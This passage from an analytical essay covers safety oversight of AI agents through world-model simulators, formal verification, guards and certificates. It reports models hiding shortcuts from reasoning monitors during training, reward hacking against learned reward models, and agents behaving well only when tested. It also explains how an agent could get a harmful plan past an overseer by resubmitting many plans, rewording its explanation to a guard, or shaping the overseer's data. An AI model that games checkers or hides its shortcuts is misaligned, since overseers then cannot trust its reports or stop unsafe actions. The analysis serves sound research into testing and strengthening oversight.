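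They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. However, the agent needs accurate predictions only for the plan it carries out, and it can correct course along the way. The overseer needs them for every plan it might approve, but it can refuse any plan whose outcome it can't predict.

Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is a benefit when the model is readable, because a regulator can dispute a written limit on friction. But stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true, and a latent simulator leaves most of its assumptions implicit in its weights.

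Dalrymple and colleagues expect readable world models to be easier to build than readable policies in some domains, but they leave the question to be settled domain by domain. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strong player's policy. The bag of sweets may be the opposite case, because "keep the opening up and move slowly" is a simple policy but nobody has a simple model of how the sweets move.

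*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a limit for every sound verification system, meaning one that never proves a false statement, whose proofs a program can list. However much computing power it has, such a system can't verify cases that contain more than a certain amount of information. This limit is less serious for an overseer than it sounds, because a sound verifier that can't prove a safe plan safe will reject it, which reduces performance but doesn't let a dangerous plan through. An error in the world model can let one through even when the proof is correct.

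Software has a modelling gap too. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves safety properties of a framework that controls what an AI agent may do. The proof applies to an abstract state machine rather than the running Python program, and the state machine omits timing, hardware and concurrency. The paper also reports a case in which the proof passed every check although nothing monitored safety at runtime. A specification can be trivially true, as when the list of protected files is empty and every agent therefore satisfies the rule never to delete a protected file. The paper proposes also checking that each safety condition can apply.

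### Narrower guarantees

By mid-2025, researchers broadly agreed that existing methods could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that quantitative and formal methods could not yet do this, though it recommends more work on them. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a workshop of the US National Science Foundation, adds that formal verification scales poorly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. For example, no formula defines whether a piece of advice is harmful.

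Some of the 2026 proposals are more modest. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formally proving that an agent can operate only within approved systems, that access controls decide which resources a process can read or write, and that limits on sending data out hold. Writing verified software used to take a lot of expert labour, but the paper predicts that AI coding agents will make such proofs much easier to produce. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated partial successes of this kind.

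These guarantees are easier to obtain because they limit what the agent can do without requiring a prediction of what happens afterwards. Easier proofs would make such guarantees more common but would not make a learned simulator's predictions more accurate. The case for approving plans by simulation therefore depends on how much optimization pressure the agent puts on the simulator. That pressure depends on whether the agent and the overseer share a model, the overseer keeps a separate one, the agent trains on the overseer's verdicts, or the agent influences the data the overseer learns from.

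### One world model or two

In the earlier example, 1,000 plans all have a real failure risk of 5 percent. The agent's model estimates each risk with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the agent submits the plan that looks safest. The overseer estimates that plan's risk with equal accuracy and approves the plan if its own estimate is below 2 percent. The table shows how the result depends on the correlation between the two models' errors for the same plan, assuming the errors are normal and independent across plans.

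| Correlation between the two models' errors | Chance that the overseer approves the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.75 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 43% |
| 1 (one shared model) | 74% |

If the agent and the overseer share one model, an error that makes an unsafe plan look safe to the agent also makes it look safe to the overseer. The overseer's check can still catch a predicted failure that the agent's objective ignores, such as a spill during a fast delivery, but it can't catch a failure that the model doesn't predict. In the maze task, the gradient-based planner found errors of this kind in its model.

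A separate model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation from safety engineering, in which two components that each fail independently once in 100 cases fail together once in 10,000. If the second instead fails in half the cases where the first does, they fail together once in 200. Wang and colleagues warn that shared data and representations produce such joint failures. Ensembles have the same weakness, so an overseer gains more from different recordings, another sensor or a physical formula than from a second set of random starting weights.

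The best evidence for using a separate model is that the Veo simulator accurately ranked robot policies that had learned elsewhere. But that experiment compared average success rates, and nobody used the simulator to approve individual plans. The claim that a separate model protects against an optimizing agent is an inference from the statistics.

It also depends on how many plans the agent may submit. The 0.1 percent in the table applies to a single submission. If the agent can submit all 1,000 plans in turn, the chance that the overseer approves at least one is 74 percent, the same as with a shared model. The agent can do this without access to the overseer's model, because it only needs to see whether each plan is approved.

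### When the agent trains on the verdicts

Rewarding an agent for approved plans makes it more likely to propose such plans again, whether the overseer approved them because they were safe or because its model was wrong. The robot experiments did not reward a policy for getting dangerous actions past a latent filter, so the closest evidence comes from language models trained against other kinds of learned checkers.

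Google published one such case in October 2026 in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). In a small, non-production training run, a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent, while solution features associated with cheating increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

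If those features track the number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Undisclosed shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while disclosed ones fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the disclosed shortcuts would have seen a 10 percent drop, even though the total grew by about a quarter. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in disclosure, though this is still one small run.

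Training against a checker may make a model's reasoning less revealing even if the checker sees only its output. A research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, describes simple training tasks in which the penalty applied only to a model's final output. Penalizing the output for mentioning a form of cheating also led the model to stop mentioning it in its reasoning.

These results carry over only partly to world models. A language model can stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it, but a robot can't change where its arm goes by describing the motion differently. To get past a simulator, the agent has to find an action whose consequences the simulator mispredicts. The results do show that a drop in alarms during training can mean the checker has become less informative.

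Conservative training beforehand may not prevent this. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, varying the strength of a setting that keeps the model close to the original. They then trained each version against three learned reward models and compared the reward with accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of reward hacking, which adds up how much the reward exceeded accuracy, was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

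This evidence is weak. The study reports one figure for each of three settings, and three figures would fall in rising order by chance one time in six. The same setting also changed the strength of a penalty in the second stage, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage. The measure divides by the starting reward and once reached about −3 million for the least conservative version, so the totals may partly reflect the scaling. Sahoo and colleagues explain the effect by a loss of variety in the model's answers, but their measurements show almost no difference in variety, and the proof in their appendix implies the opposite trend. The study is a reason to retest a conservatively trained agent after further training, but it doesn't establish that conservatism causes reward hacking.

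### When the agent shapes the overseer's data

Most overseers will learn from experience, and the agent's behaviour produces much of that experience. This can help. For example, WoVR updated its video simulator with recordings of the improved policy, and the simulator then trained better policies.

But a blocked plan never runs, so the overseer sees real outcomes only for plans it approved. If it wrongly blocks a safe lift, no outcome reveals the mistake, so overly cautious errors persist. The overseer can discover a dangerous error, such as approving the twist of the bag, but only after it causes a spill.

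The agent's choices can also make the data misleading. Suppose the overseer sorts motions by speed and has recorded 1,000 quick motions without a spill. It can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of such motions cause a spill. But if all 1,000 kept the bag upright, this figure doesn't apply to a quick motion that turns the bag over, even though the overseer puts both in the same category. An agent could create this problem unintentionally, by preferring upright motions until a new task rewards a different one.

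The earlier pedestrian experiment showed that a change of policy alone can invalidate a prediction region calibrated on older behaviour. We can only infer whether an agent would deliberately build up a harmless record. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the related possibility that a system recognizes a test and behaves well only during it. The overseer can reduce both risks by choosing some of the trials itself, but those trials use resources without advancing the agent's task.

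### Guards for agents that use computers

A language model can act as a software agent's world model by predicting in words what each action will do, such as running a command, sending an email or changing a record. Suppose a user asks the agent to free some disk space, and it proposes to delete a folder called "old". The guard uses the model to predict that unneeded files will disappear, and approves. If the folder contains the only copy of the user's tax records, the prediction is wrong, and training the model on more data from other people's computers would not have helped. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about physics: even a perfect model of how things change can't determine whether an action is safe without facts about the current state.

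A rule that allows deletion only in one temporary folder would have protected the records without predicting anything. *Containment Verification* can prove such rules when they refer to the type of action, its arguments and the recorded state of the system. No rule of this form can tell a cruel email from a kind one, because both use the same action. A designer can therefore use proven rules for the actions that must never happen and leave the guard to judge the rest. A wrong prediction then does little harm if the guard only advises a person, but much more if it has the authority to release a payment.

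Two error rates matter for such a guard: the share of harmful actions it approves and the share of harmless ones it blocks. Wrongly blocked actions add up quickly over a long task. If a guard blocks 3 percent of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it interrupts 70 percent of harmless 40-action tasks, and users may switch it off.

The first rate means little if it is measured on a fixed list of harmful actions, because an agent can revise its proposal after a refusal. If the guard reads the agent's own explanation, the agent can reword it without changing the action, which is the same weakness that limited the comparison between robots and language models. A useful test would fix the harmful effect, let the agent vary the wording and the commands, and count how many attempts it needs to get approval. The designer can also show the guard the exact command and the contents of the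 folder but withhold the explanation.

### What a credible certificate needs

A certificate should state the equipment, conditions and kinds of action for which it holds, and how the system will detect that it has left them. Zou adds that a vehicle must also work out what such a change implies for safety. For example, it must estimate how its own risk changes when visibility falls, which requires more than having learned that fog and collisions occur together. These safeguards can leave work undone. UNISafe left up to a third of trials unfinished because it blocked uncertain actions. A detector can also miss a change, as the ensemble did when the floor became slippery.

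The designer should also test the checker by running a search that is rewarded for finding plans that the checker approves but that fail in reality. The search should use the same kind of planner as the deployed agent and make at least as many attempts as the agent will have. The designer should measure how the number of successful deceptions grows with the number of attempts, because finding none in 1,000 attempts is weak evidence that there would be none in 100,000. Tests on the real system break things, and replacing it with a physics engine avoids this but introduces the engine's own errors. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of guarantees to fall as designers reuse specifications and verification tools, but these tests don't get that saving because they have to be repeated for every stronger agent.

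Outcomes from the real system are the only direct check on the simulator, and many are needed when failures are rare. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails exactly that often would still complete a million miles without a failure 37 percent of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a car fails less often than that takes about three million miles without a failure. For the robot arm, showing that fewer than one run in 1,000 causes a spill takes about 3,000 runs without a spill, all with the policy that the designer will deploy. If that policy is trained further, the count generally has to start again. The same outcomes can also be used to train a risk score, which in the robot arena predicted danger better than disagreement between models did.

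The claim should cover a limited number of steps. Dalrymple and colleagues propose deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. A short horizon leaves less time for prediction errors to build up, and each renewal starts from a fresh observation. But the risks of successive periods still add up. If the arm renews its certificate every 100 steps and each period allows a failure risk of 0.1 percent, an hour of operation contains 540 periods and the total risk can be as high as 42 percent. A short horizon also makes it easy to miss slow harm, such as a motion that is safe for the next second but leaves the arm in a position it can't recover from.

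Finally, the fallback should not depend on the model whose failure it is meant to handle. The latent filters break this rule because their fallback policies learned in the same imagined futures as the value function. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a backup system with a simpler specification and weaker assumptions about the world. They note that switching off is not enough for a moving car.

A simpler backup can rescue the system from fewer situations, so the agent has to operate more cautiously. Suppose a car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, its cameras and world model can identify obstacles 60 metres away, and its backup uses a separate range sensor that reaches only 25 metres. Ignoring reaction time, the car could stop within 60 metres from 97 kilometres per hour, but the backup can guarantee a stop only from 62. For a software agent, the equivalent backup is a saved copy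 of the system that an administrator can restore. Saving and restoring it takes storage and time, and restoring it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.
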